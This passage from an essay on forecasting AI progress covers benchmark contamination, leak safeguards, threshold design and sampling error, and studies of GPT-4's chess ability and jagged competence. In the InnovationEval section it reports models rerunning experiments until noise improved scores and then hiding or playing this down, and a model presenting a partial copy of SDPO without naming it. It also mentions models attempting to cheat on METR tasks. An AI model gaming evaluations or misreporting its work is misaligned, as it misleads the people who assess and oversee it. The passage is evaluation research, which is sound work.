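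OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July. The top score on the 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Engineers put the figure at 34.1%. For 9.4% of the problems, the fault they chose most often was that the tests were too lenient, which raises scores. That leaves about 25% with faults that should mostly lower scores, yet the top score was higher than the roughly 75% of problems without such faults. The engineers may have been too strict, or the models may have made lucky guesses or copied solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

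### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked its several hundred original problems, and a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A program checks each answer, and nearly all the problems are secret. Fortune (2025) reports that models such as GPT-4 scored below 2%, and that OpenAI's o3 reached just over 25% in a December 2024 demonstration.

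Epoch AI disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. OpenAI gets only the problems for those 50, which make up the held-out set. Epoch AI was still preparing the held-out set in January 2025, so it could not have used the set to check o3's score before the announcement. Many of the mathematicians had not known that OpenAI was paying.

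OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems, and a reader of *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, another LessWrong post, wanted it in writing. Somebody who had worked on o3 said that the company had not used the problems to guide the model's development at all. A comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle* points out that even a company that keeps such a promise could gain from having the problems. For example, it could build several versions of a model that grades mathematical reasoning, keep whichever does best on FrontierMath, and use it in training. The problems would not enter the training data, but selecting the grader this way would still pass information from the test to the final model.

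In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The following month, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the remaining 338 problems, of which 43 belong to Tier 4, the hardest group. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the time, according to its *AI in math*. Wrong answer keys may have caused some of that apparent limit.

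Tier 4 is now nearly solved. GPT-5 Pro once led on the old version by solving 6 of 48 problems, according to Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the scores below. The last column converts them to problems solved, assuming that the models were tested on the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

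| Model | Tier 4 (v2) score | Problems solved, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

OpenAI, which published this table, also paid for the benchmark and can see part of it. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found that on launch day OpenAI briefly altered the FrontierMath scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, which made Astra's lead look much bigger. There is still good reason to think the ability is real. OpenAI's announcement also describes a proof, found with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best previous bound was 240, so the proof could not have been leaked beforehand.

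### How leaks imitate the explanations

Contamination makes any score too high, but it does more harm when the purpose is to compare explanations. Suppose AI can solve 60% of new problems in both a popular branch of mathematics and an obscure one. In the popular branch, 40% of the test problems have leaked, and in the obscure one only 5% have. If a model gets 95% of leaked problems right, its scores are

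popular branch: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 95% = 74%

obscure branch: 0.95 × 60% + 0.05 × 95% = 62%

A forecaster would see a 12-point advantage for the branch with more written examples, as the data explanation predicts, even though the model is equally good at both. Random noise would only make the comparison less precise, but leaks bias it in favor of the data explanation, because answers are most likely to leak where people write most about the subject.

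Real results can look like this too. Ganhotra cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of Python exercises. Models did 32% to 62.5% better on the exercises most like their training data than on those least like it. Either learning a general skill from many examples or remembering particular answers could produce that gap. Testing models on new exercises of the same kind would distinguish these explanations, because only the general skill would help.

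Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark's can produce the results that the verifiability explanation predicts. A company could collect thousands of fixed issues from other Python projects and use reinforcement learning to reward a model for passing their tests, without copying any benchmark problem. If the model then gains 20 points on SWE-bench Verified but only 3 on repairs that companies need, a forecaster who sees only the benchmark will overestimate how much automatic checks improved programming. This training is hardest to set up where no automatic check exists, so it tends to widen the gap between checkable and judgment-heavy work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare such training to teaching a student to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. A second test of the same work in a different format can expose gains that are specific to the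 benchmark.

Leaks and targeted practice can't explain all progress, though. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game whose name Epoch AI keeps secret, so no company is likely to have trained a model specifically on that game.

### A test of invention that newer models could remember

Epoch AI's InnovationEval shows how a leak can appear between one generation of models and the next. It tests whether AI can invent a training method as good as one people recently invented. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, in which the human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and was told to beat a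 strong existing method.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI adjusted for this and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method did not help at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and their reports hid or played this down.

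GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI finished writing up the results. Both models had more recent training data, which probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO but never mentioned SDPO in its report. Owen and Bye could tell because Astra had searched the starting code for the term "SDPO", and they attribute its score mostly to memory. Fable 5.1 also tried SDPO but dropped it after several bad results.

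Anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that AI had become much better at inventing training methods within months. They would have wrongly counted this as evidence against the data explanation, since an invention is supposed to be something the training data doesn't contain. The test then measured whether a model could carry out a known idea. The results are still informative, because neither of the newer models matched the original result even with this advantage.

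### Safeguards and what defeats them

Keeping items secret is the most obvious protection, but it can fail when a sponsor gets access, as happened with FrontierMath. As with the invented programming languages, testing a model also reveals the questions to the company that runs it. Withholding the solutions offers limited protection, because a company with the questions can hire experts to solve them. Published records of a model's answers can also leak items, so Epoch AI blocks bots from the records it publishes, and for FrontierMath it shows only models' answers to public problems.

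Testers can also use items written after a model's training data ends. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, by building a second version from flaws dated June to August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original to 39.0% on the new version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memory may not explain all of the drop, since the newer flaws could simply be harder to exploit. Testers could check this by having people attempt both sets. This approach also depends on knowing when a model's training data ends, which companies may not disclose, and new items are only new until the next models are trained, as happened with the SDPO paper.

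If only public items are available, a tester can rewrite them. A rewritten mathematics problem might have different numbers and a different story, so that the remembered answer is wrong. However, a model that remembers the method can still solve it, and rewriting can accidentally make a problem harder. Testers can correct for this added difficulty by also rewriting some brand-new problems. If rewriting lowers scores from 80% to 70% on the old problems and from 62% to 58% on the new ones, the rewriting itself accounts for about 4 points of the drop on the old problems, and memory of the originals accounts for about 6.

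A canary string is a long random code that test makers put in their files. Before training, AI companies can search for the code and delete any document that contains it. A tester can also ask a finished model to complete the code, and a model that succeeds was almost certainly trained on the files. But companies don't have to delete these documents, and the code is usually missing when somebody retypes a problem or discusses it elsewhere. A canary string could not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because the human fixes were public on GitHub before anyone made a benchmark from them.

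When an independent group runs a benchmark, the company can't choose flattering settings and the group can prevent cheating during the test, but it can't remove answers the model has already memorized. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it cuts off the network and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the human fix. Independent results can differ a lot from a company's own. In October 2024, Anthropic reported 65% for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs.

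Audits find wrong answer keys and unfair tests that the other safeguards miss, but only in the items they examine. OpenAI examined the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 tended to fail, so it would have missed most of those where lenient tests let a bad patch through. Asking a model to recite a fix can also miss leaks, since a model that fails may still have learned from the fix. Ganhotra wants every published score to come with a record of the audit, the checks for leaks, and a separate score on the clean items. Epoch AI started its own programme of benchmark audits in October 2026, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*.

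### Where to put the threshold

A new test could repeat SWE-bench Verified with private company code, which no model should have read. The check and the programming language would stay the same, so the test could show how much a model's results depend on having seen the particular projects it works on.

A threshold has to be based on the current score and the current rate of progress. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow about 100-fold in two years. On METR's curve, with a β of 0.86, the log-odds of success would rise by about 4 (0.86 × ln 100). A benchmark on which the best model scores 45% today would reach 98% by the end of 2028, which is too close to the maximum to separate any explanations. A benchmark at 10% today would reach about 85%.

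Starting near zero is risky as well, because a score of 0% doesn't show whether models are close to success or far from it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a set of 68 open problems in September 2026, and scores on it began near zero. MindStudio reports that Astra had solved two of the problems, or 3%, so one more solution would have raised its score by half.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests four ways to avoid benchmark ceilings: add images, make tasks longer, accept answers that are hard to grade, or set problems that no human expert can solve. Accepting hard-to-grade answers makes a task less checkable, so it is a poor choice for a question meant to separate explanations unless checkability is the predictor being tested.

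Suppose scores on private-code problems start at 10%. Under the common-curve view, the central forecast for the end of 2028 is 85%. On a narrow reading of the data explanation, the gain in log-odds might be only half as large because the private code stays out of training, which makes the central forecast about 45%. Both forecasts are very uncertain. With a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, they give the following probabilities for different thresholds.

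| Threshold | Chance of yes, common-curve view | Chance of yes, data explanation | A yes favours the common curve by | A no favours data by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 70% | 0.73 | 0.24 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| 85% | 0.51 | 0.10 | 5 | 1.8 |

A "no" is very informative but unlikely when the threshold is low, and so is a "yes" when it is high. A threshold of about 70%, between the two forecasts, is best on average. If the two explanations start out equally likely, picking the one that the answer favours will be right about 75% of the time at this threshold, compared with 69% at the low one and 71% at the high one.

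### Sampling error and lucky winners

The items in a benchmark are a sample of all the problems it could have included. With n items and a success rate p, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 300 items has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the margin of error at 95% confidence is about 4.5 points either way. On the 41 private problems of Tier 4, a score of 88% has a standard error of 5 points, and a 90% threshold would separate 36 solved problems from 37. Even Astra's lead of four problems over Fable 5.1 is weak evidence. If Astra solved everything that Fable 5.1 did and four more, the difference could still be chance, because when two equally good models differ on four problems, one of them solves all four one time in eight.

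Running a model several times averages out the randomness in its answers, but doesn't make up for a benchmark having few items. Epoch AI's error bars extend one standard error on each side, so they are about half as wide as a 95% interval.

Luck also distorts questions about the top score, because the top model is often the luckiest. Suppose five models can each solve 65% of problems like those in the test, and the threshold is 70%. With 100 items, each model has a 17% chance of reaching the threshold by luck. If their luck is independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 60%. With 300 items, that chance is still about 18%. OpenAI's launch table adds to the effect by reporting each model's highest score at any level of reasoning effort. Picking the best model on one set of items and scoring it on another would correct for this.

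### Attempts, tools, money and faulty benchmarks

Test settings can affect a score as much as the model does. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, according to OpenAI. A question with a 90% threshold therefore has no clear answer unless it fixes the number of attempts. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI improved the software through which models work and changed the token limits.

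The rules must also cover cheating. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures, at 71 hours when it left them out, and at more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

A spending limit in dollars counts cheaper computing as progress. According to research that Stewart summarises, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. If that continues, $20 will buy in two years what costs over $3,000 now. A dollar limit makes sense for a question about what AI can do in practice, but a token limit, such as FrontierMath's million tokens per problem, is better for a question about what models have learned.

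Finally, the benchmark may change or disappear before the question resolves. A question that relied on OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified scores would have lost its source in February 2026. A question about FrontierMath Tier 4 would have become ambiguous in June, when corrections changed answers and removed seven problems. Whoever decides which items are faulty shouldn't know which ones the models solved, because reviewers who check only the failures will remove faulty items that lower the score and leave those that raise it.

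These rules cover most of the problems:

1. Measure the current score on the same items and settings that the question will use.
2. Put the threshold where the explanations disagree most, well away from zero and from the highest score that sound items allow.
3. Use at least 300 items, and choose the best model on a separate set.
4. Fix the attempts, tools and spending.
5. Name an independent tester, and ignore companies' own tables.
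6. Name the version, the procedure for removing faulty items, and the point at which the question becomes void.

In the private-code example, choosing problems that a model usually fails tends to select faulty ones. More than half of the problems that OpenAI audited after o3's failures were broken. An engineer therefore has to solve every problem from its description alone before the test. An open-weight model should provide the starting score, because the testers can run it on their own computers without revealing the problems to any company. The probabilities in the table are 0.73 under the common-curve view and 0.24 under the narrow data explanation. The effort explanation might imply about 0.7, since companies have an obvious reason to sell AI that works on private code. The question would therefore hardly separate effort from the common curve.

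> By 31 December 2028, will an AI model solve at least 70% of the problems in an independent test on private code? The test must use 300 Python problems from at least ten organisations that have never published the code or let an AI developer train on it. For each problem, an engineer who has not seen the original fix must have written, from the description alone, a patch that passes the hidden tests. An open-weight model released between 1 July and 31 December 2026 must solve between 5% and 15% of the 300 problems. The testers use 100 other problems to choose the best of at least three companies' most capable public models, and only that model's score on the 300 counts. Every model gets one attempt per problem, two million tokens, the same published tools and no internet access. Cheating counts as failure. After the test, three engineers who do not know which problems the model solved review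 all 300 and remove the faulty ones by majority vote. The answer is yes if the model solved at least 70% of the rest. A test does not count if the engineers remove more than 60 problems, or if its organisers withdraw it by 31 December 2028 because answers leaked. If several tests qualify, the first one published decides, in its original version. If none qualifies, the question is void.

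## Chess in GPT-4: when an undisclosed training choice decides the result

A company can legitimately train a model on a whole kind of task, but this causes a problem for forecasters similar to contamination, which gives a model the answers to one test. If outsiders don't know about the training, they may credit the improvement to the nature of the task. The best-known example is the jump in chess ability between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Karpathy attributes it to added chess data, though many people took it for general progress.

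### What OpenAI disclosed, and what the games show

Karpathy calls the added data public information that he saw on the internet. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023), published nine months after GPT-4, discloses in an appendix that GPT-4's training data included chess games written as lists of moves. The games were only by players with an Elo rating (the standard chess rating) of at least 1800, the level of a strong club player. The appendix doesn't give the number of games or say whether GPT-3.5 was also trained on them. To show that the games caused most of the improvement, OpenAI would have to compare GPT-4 with a copy trained without them.

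In March 2024, the chief executive of the search company Kagi gave several models the same 1,000 chess puzzles. *Each LLM is given the same 1000 chess puzzles to solve* lists the results, including these:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.3% | 68.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4 | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Mistral Large | 0.4% | 81.3% |

Claude 3 Opus was about as capable as GPT-4 overall, so it can stand in, very roughly, for a GPT-4 trained without the added games. On that assumption, general progress explains 4.9 points of the 17.2-point gap between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, or 28%. Measured in log-odds, it explains about half the gap. Neither figure is reliable, because outsiders don't know how much chess was in Opus's training data.

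The size of the improvement also depends on which GPT-3.5 model GPT-4 is compared with. GPT-4 played chess worse than GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model OpenAI released in September 2023 that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. Mathieu Acher's *Debunking the Chessboard* analyses 878 games by four OpenAI models and finds that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1750 Elo, while the chat version of GPT-4 was much more brittle. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, reports that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could beat him, but GPT-4 couldn't get through a game without a few illegal moves.

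This doesn't refute Karpathy, since GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct came out six months after GPT-4 and OpenAI may have trained it on the same games. Acher concludes that training a model for chat makes it worse at chess. Some of the skill may still be there but hard to reach through a conversation. In experiments that Willison (2024) describes, a model played much better after seeing three examples of positions and good answers. It also played better when it repeated all the earlier moves before choosing one. A chess score therefore depends partly on the format of the question.

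Even a count of illegal moves needs interpretation. Acher found an illegal move in 16% of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's games against the chess engine Stockfish. But in 49 of those 70 games, the illegal move was "1-0", the notation for a win by White. The model was nearly always playing Black in a losing position, so this might be counted as resigning.

### What the case implies for each explanation

Checkability didn't change, so it can't explain the improvement. A program could always tell at once whether a chess move was legal, and engines could rate its quality. The case also shows that a perfect check isn't enough to make a general model good at a task. Wei's law allows for this, since it concerns how easy a task is to train on, and somebody still has to do the training. Engineers who did use the check had specialised programs play huge numbers of games against themselves, and the resulting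 programs beat the best human players.

The public supply of chess games can't explain much either, because anyone could download millions of them before GPT-4. If Karpathy is right, OpenAI changed how many of these games it used. The data explanation therefore has two versions, one about the data that exists and one about the data in a model's training set. Outsiders can estimate how much data exists, but usually only the company knows how much it chose to use, so counting public examples tests only the first version.

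There is good evidence that the language models learned by imitating game records. Carlini gave GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct the same positions with two histories, one real and one full of absurd but legal moves. It solved only half as many positions after the absurd history, whereas an ordinary chess engine would choose the same move either way. The model may have inferred from the strange moves that the players were weak, or it may have lost track of the board. The model could also play well in positions that had never appeared online, so it had learned more than a list of known moves.

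The effort explanation fits best, but the effort was probably small. Filtering a free collection of games by rating might take an engineer a few days, so a forecaster who measured effort by spending would have missed it.

The common-curve view explains part of the result. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* tested models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, and the larger ones solved more chess puzzles without extra training. Extra training on easy puzzles raised average scores but didn't help with puzzles rated 2000 or higher. Chess is little use for testing the simulation gap, because a game played in text is a real game. It is slight evidence against the tacit-knowledge explanation, because a model learned some of strong players' judgment from their moves, even though the players can't fully explain it.

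### Effort as a cause and as a route

Checkability and expected profit both attract effort, and effort raises ability:

```
expected profit ───> training effort ───> ability
                            ^                ^
                            |                |
                      checkability ──────────┘
```

The direct arrow from checkability to ability means that a good check helps even when spending stays the same, because each training run teaches the model more and the model can use the check while it works. Checkability also improves ability by increasing effort, since a company is more likely to pay for training when it sees an easy way to do it. Effort also has causes unrelated to checks, such as profit or an employee who likes chess.

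Suppose a reliable check for tax returns would raise AI's success rate by 10 percentage points at current spending. It would also lead companies to spend another $40 million on training, which would raise the success rate by 20 more points. The total effect of the check is 30 points, but a comparison that holds spending fixed would show only 10.

Both numbers are correct. The 30 is useful for forecasting which work AI will do well in 2028, because companies will respond to the check, while the 10 is useful for judging whether a check makes learning more efficient. A forecaster who controls for effort and finds a small difference has shown that most of the effect goes through companies' decisions, which is consistent with the claim that AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check.

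Holding effort fixed can also introduce a bias. If a hard-to-check task received as much effort as an easy-to-check one, it must have attracted that effort for a reason other than checkability, most likely profit. Profitable work may also have more customers, who supply examples and report mistakes. Their help would make AI better at the hard-to-check tasks, so checkability would look less important than it is. To avoid the bias, a forecaster would need to match the tasks on profit as well as effort.

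### How much of the effort outsiders can see

Adjusting for effort requires a measure of it. Transparency scores are public and numerical, but they measure disclosure rather than effort. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, gives companies points for disclosing information such as data sources, labour and computing power. A company can score well whether it works intensely on chess or ignores it, and an average over many topics can't show which. The scores are mainly useful for deciding which companies' other statements are worth reading.

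Technical reports contain more detail. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, from June 2026, describes a model trained on 30 trillion tokens of text from sources including the web, public code, books, academic papers, news and "domain-specific materials". A later phase of 3.55 trillion tokens put more weight on science, mathematics and code. Microsoft AI then used reinforcement learning to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for coding and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. These details are good evidence of the company's broad priorities. But a category like "domain-specific materials" could easily include a collection of chess games, so a summary at this level of detail would not have revealed OpenAI's decision.

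Purchases are the best evidence of what companies want their models to practise. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, count more than 35 young companies that sell training environments. Some sell copies of popular websites' interfaces for agents to practise on, often for about $20,000 a site, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. Code is also in high demand, and the analysts believe buyers have acquired failed startups just for their private code. They think Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, while OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall.

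Most of these figures are the analysts' own estimates, and low or falling purchases don't show that a company has lost interest. Google already owns programs like Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't need to buy copies. OpenAI is building its own team to produce human data, which could reduce its purchases while its effort rises. An environment bought in 2026 may also train a model released in 2028.

Hiring is most useful as a sign of what companies are training models to do when the work is hard to check, because experts do the checking. Kourabi and Patel describe firms such as Mercor, Surge and Handshake that find doctors, lawyers and financiers to design tasks, write solutions and grade answers, usually for at least three months. Spending on photography, music and design has started to rise. A sudden increase in job advertisements for literary critics would be a good reason to expect better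 commentary on poems, though the advertisements might not name the company paying for the work. Hiring is also a better guide to which skills companies are working on than to how much effort they are putting in, since one critic might write a few examples or a grading guide that a model uses a million times.

None of these indicators would have revealed the chess data in GPT-4 before the appendix came out. The games were free, filtering them didn't require grandmasters, and the company chose when to disclose the data. Outsiders can use such indicators to show that effort was high, but their absence is only weak evidence that effort was low.

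### Superhuman Othello and the problem of interest

A question can also fail because companies make no effort. An old puzzle among forecasters concerns Othello, a board game simpler than chess. Suppose that in 2000 someone forecasts that by 2020 a program will play Othello better than any person after learning only from games against itself. By 2020, the method behind AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go this way, would very probably have worked for Othello too. But if nobody built the program, the forecast is wrong, and a forecaster who understood the technology perfectly gets no credit.

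A no can become much weaker evidence if the question also resolves as no when nobody tries. Suppose that one explanation gives a serious attempt a 90% chance of success, and another gives it 30%. A failed attempt would favour the second explanation by a factor of 7 (0.7 / 0.1). If there is also a 60% chance that nobody tries, the probability of a no is 0.64 under the first explanation (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 0.88 under the second (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7), so a no favours the second by a factor of only 1.4. A yes still favours the first by a factor of 3. Hidden training instead mainly weakens a yes, as in the example of commentary on poems.

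The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was a proposal to deal with such cases. AI researchers would volunteer to judge questions from any forecasting project. They could consider what would have happened if someone had tried. For Othello, they would judge whether an experiment with 2020 technology and a fixed budget would have produced a superhuman program, and they would need to be more than 95% confident. They could also settle definitions, such as how much built-in knowledge a program may have and still count as learning from self-play alone. Because the number of judges had no fixed limit, the organisers could choose them at random for each case.

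This would probably work well for Othello, because AlphaZero had already mastered harder games, but it would work badly for commentary on poems, where the judge would have no similar success to go on. A judge who believes the verifiability explanation would probably decide that an attempt would have failed, and one who believes in a common curve would probably decide the opposite. The verdict would depend on the theory the question is supposed to test.

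A council is more useful for judging things that did happen. It could decide whether a project with a given budget amounted to a serious attempt, or whether a company's statement about its training was specific enough. If nobody made a serious attempt, the question should be void, though paying for an attempt is better where that is affordable.

### Ways to limit the effect of hidden choices

Testers can choose tasks that companies have little reason to train on. In one Epoch AI test, a model plays eight games of Earthborne Rangers, a niche card game, to learn and then two that count. This approach weakens once a test becomes well known, because companies then have a reason to train on it. Chess has little commercial value, but Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, from February 2026, advertises a public chess ranking that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led at the time. Tasks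 that interest nobody, such as programming in Brainfuck, also tend to have little data.

Companies cannot train a model on a task that is revealed only after the model is finished, provided that testers have recorded the model's exact version first. As with the invented programming languages, companies can still train on similar tasks.

Another approach is to ask a conditional question, such as whether a model will reach some level if its developer discloses that it trained for the task. The condition removes the cases where nobody tried, but adds selection bias. Suppose companies make 20 serious efforts and half succeed. They disclose nine of the ten successes and three of the ten failures. The success rate is then 75% among the 12 disclosed efforts, compared with 50% among all 20. Requiring disclosure before the results are known would remove this bias, but not the bias that arises because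 companies choose tasks they expect to master.

A comparison between companies can avoid much of this because every company faces the same task. Chess is equally checkable for all of them and the same public games are available to all, so neither checkability nor the public supply of data could explain a difference between companies' models of equal general ability. Willison noted in 2024 that no company except OpenAI had a model with any talent for chess, and thought the games in GPT-4's training data explained why. But general ability usually isn't equal. Google's lead in early 2026 may have come from work on chess, or Gemini 3 may simply have been a better model.

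A second game helps with this. A model that is better overall should tend to lead in both games, so if one company's model leads in chess and another's leads in shogi, general ability can't explain both results. Epoch AI already runs two tests that could be compared this way, Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. The second uses the game whose name is secret. After an outside audit in October 2026, Epoch AI released a version of the chess test that reminds a model to continue if it stops without submitting a move, so fewer failures now come from the format.

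Some successes will remain impossible to explain, so forecasters can add "cannot be attributed" as a third answer. They give it a probability like any other answer, and it is scored, unlike a void question. It can count as evidence if it is more likely under one explanation than another. It also stops a success with an unknown cause from counting as full support for whichever explanation predicted success. If the third answer is by far the most likely under every explanation, though, the question isn't worth asking.

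### A question with three answers

The question below is whether there will be a reversal, where one company's model clearly beats another's at one game and clearly loses to it at a different one. The games are chess, shogi, draughts and Othello. Strong engines can check moves in all four, and none is very profitable. If two models get different results on 40% of 300 positions, the margin of error on the lead is about 7 points, so a 10-point lead in each direction is unlikely to be luck.

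The companies have to describe their training before anyone knows the scores. This helps separate deliberate effort from an accident of data collection, such as a company copying a large Japanese website full of shogi games without noticing. The probabilities are again only illustrations.

| Explanation | Reversal tied to training | Reversal that cannot be attributed | No reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
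| Effort | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Data in the training set | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Verifiability | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Common-curve view | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.85 |

A reversal that cannot be attributed would favour effort over the common-curve view by a factor of about 3.5, but would barely distinguish effort from data (0.45 / 0.40). A reversal tied to training would favour effort over data by a factor of 3. No reversal would favour the common-curve view over effort by a factor of about 2, but would not distinguish the common-curve view from verifiability.

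The rules exclude outside tools because a chess engine can greatly change the result. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes a small language model that plays at 2697 Elo with an engine's neural network built in, and at 514 without it. Under the rules, a model also receives a list of legal moves, so it doesn't lose points for misunderstanding the notation.

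> By 31 December 2028, will an independent test show that two companies' AI models each lead the other by at least 10 percentage points in a different board game? An organisation independent of AI developers prepares 300 unpublished positions each for chess, shogi, draughts and Othello, and strong engines must agree on one clearly best move in every position. Before announcing the games, it records the exact versions of the models, which must include the model that each of at least three companies describes as its most capable public one. No model may have a built-in game engine. Before the test, the organisation asks each company whether it deliberately trained its model on records, puzzles or practice games for each game. Every model gets the rules, the position, the moves that led to it and a list of legal moves, and has one attempt per position, with the same token limit and no tools.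 A comparison between two models in one game counts only if at least one of them scores between 20% and 80%, and the test qualifies only if at least three games count for every pair of companies. The answer is "no reversal" if no two models each lead the other by the required margin in a different game. It is "reversal tied to training" if there is such a pair and, for at least one of the two leads, the leading company stated beforehand that it had trained on that game and the other stated that it had not. Three AI researchers with no ties to the companies decide by majority whether the statements are clear enough. Any other reversal "cannot be attributed". If several tests qualify, the latest one published by 31 December 2028 is used. If none qualifies, the answer is based on the latest scores that Epoch AI has published by then for at least three companies on both Chess Puzzles and Mystery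 Game Puzzles. In that case, the leads must be at least 20 points, and any reversal "cannot be attributed". If those scores do not exist either, the question is void.

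## Experiments on models whose training is known

Any researcher with enough computing power can train two copies of an open model that differ only in the number of examples, or only in the reward. Any difference in ability that is too large to be luck then comes from that one change. Only OpenAI could run this kind of experiment on GPT-4, for example by training a second copy without the chess games. Forecasts about commercial models can't isolate a cause this way, because a company usually changes its data, rewards and spending together between releases.

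### A puzzle solver that fails on easy puzzles

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, trained a language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Bhatia had an algorithm solve a million random boards, wrote each board and its solution as a string of symbols, and trained the model to predict the next symbol. The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards, but it failed on a board one move from the solution. On a board that was already solved, it made a few moves and lost by trying to slide a tile that couldn't move. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

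Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million training puzzles would contain 0.3 such boards on average. A program can check easy and hard boards equally quickly, and Bhatia didn't work harder on either kind. That leaves the version of the data explanation that concerns a model's training set.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats all unevenness as gaps in coverage like this one. It uses the analogy of a bridge whose pillars stand alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. Doubling the number of pillars halves every gap, but people still spend 80% of the walk on the longer spans. Likewise, adding more data in the same mixture would raise average ability without reducing relative unevenness.

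### A network that learns part of what it needs

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) compares networks, some of which had identical training data, so gaps in coverage can't explain all of its results. Tsiokos built a task with two layers. In each round, a small network sees a board of four records, each of which puts a weight into one of five slots.

- The lower layer is addition: what is the total weight in each slot?
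- The upper layer is a forecast: will slot 1 of the next board have a low total (at most 1), a high total (at least 2) or something in between?

The correct forecast depends on a hidden switch. A high total in slot 1 turns it on, a low total turns it off, and a middle total leaves it unchanged. When the switch is off, the probabilities of low, middle and high are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. When it is on, they are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Two sequences that end with the same board can require different forecasts, so the network has to retain information about earlier boards.

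Tsiokos trained networks only on the forecast and then measured what they had learned about the totals. A simple classifier could read the slot 1 total from a network's internal state on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the four slots that don't matter to the forecast, the figure fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. With a more flexible classifier, accuracy on those four slots fell less, from about 60% to 38%, so the networks still held some of the information in a less accessible form.

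The network's average forecast error was less than one-thirtieth of the limit Tsiokos had set. But on the worst of the specially built sequences, its probabilities were off by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences from the correct ones. That is the distance between the "on" and "off" probabilities, so the network was about as wrong as if it had used the probabilities for the wrong switch position.

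A later group of three networks misread 473 boards, and 433 of those had a slot 1 total within a twelfth of a cutoff. Fewer than 4% of all boards are that close. Tsiokos also examined 42 sequences on which such networks failed. Of these failures, 20 came with a misread board, 3 were due to faulty memory of earlier boards, and 19 remain unexplained. The partly learned lower layer therefore explains at most about half of the failures.

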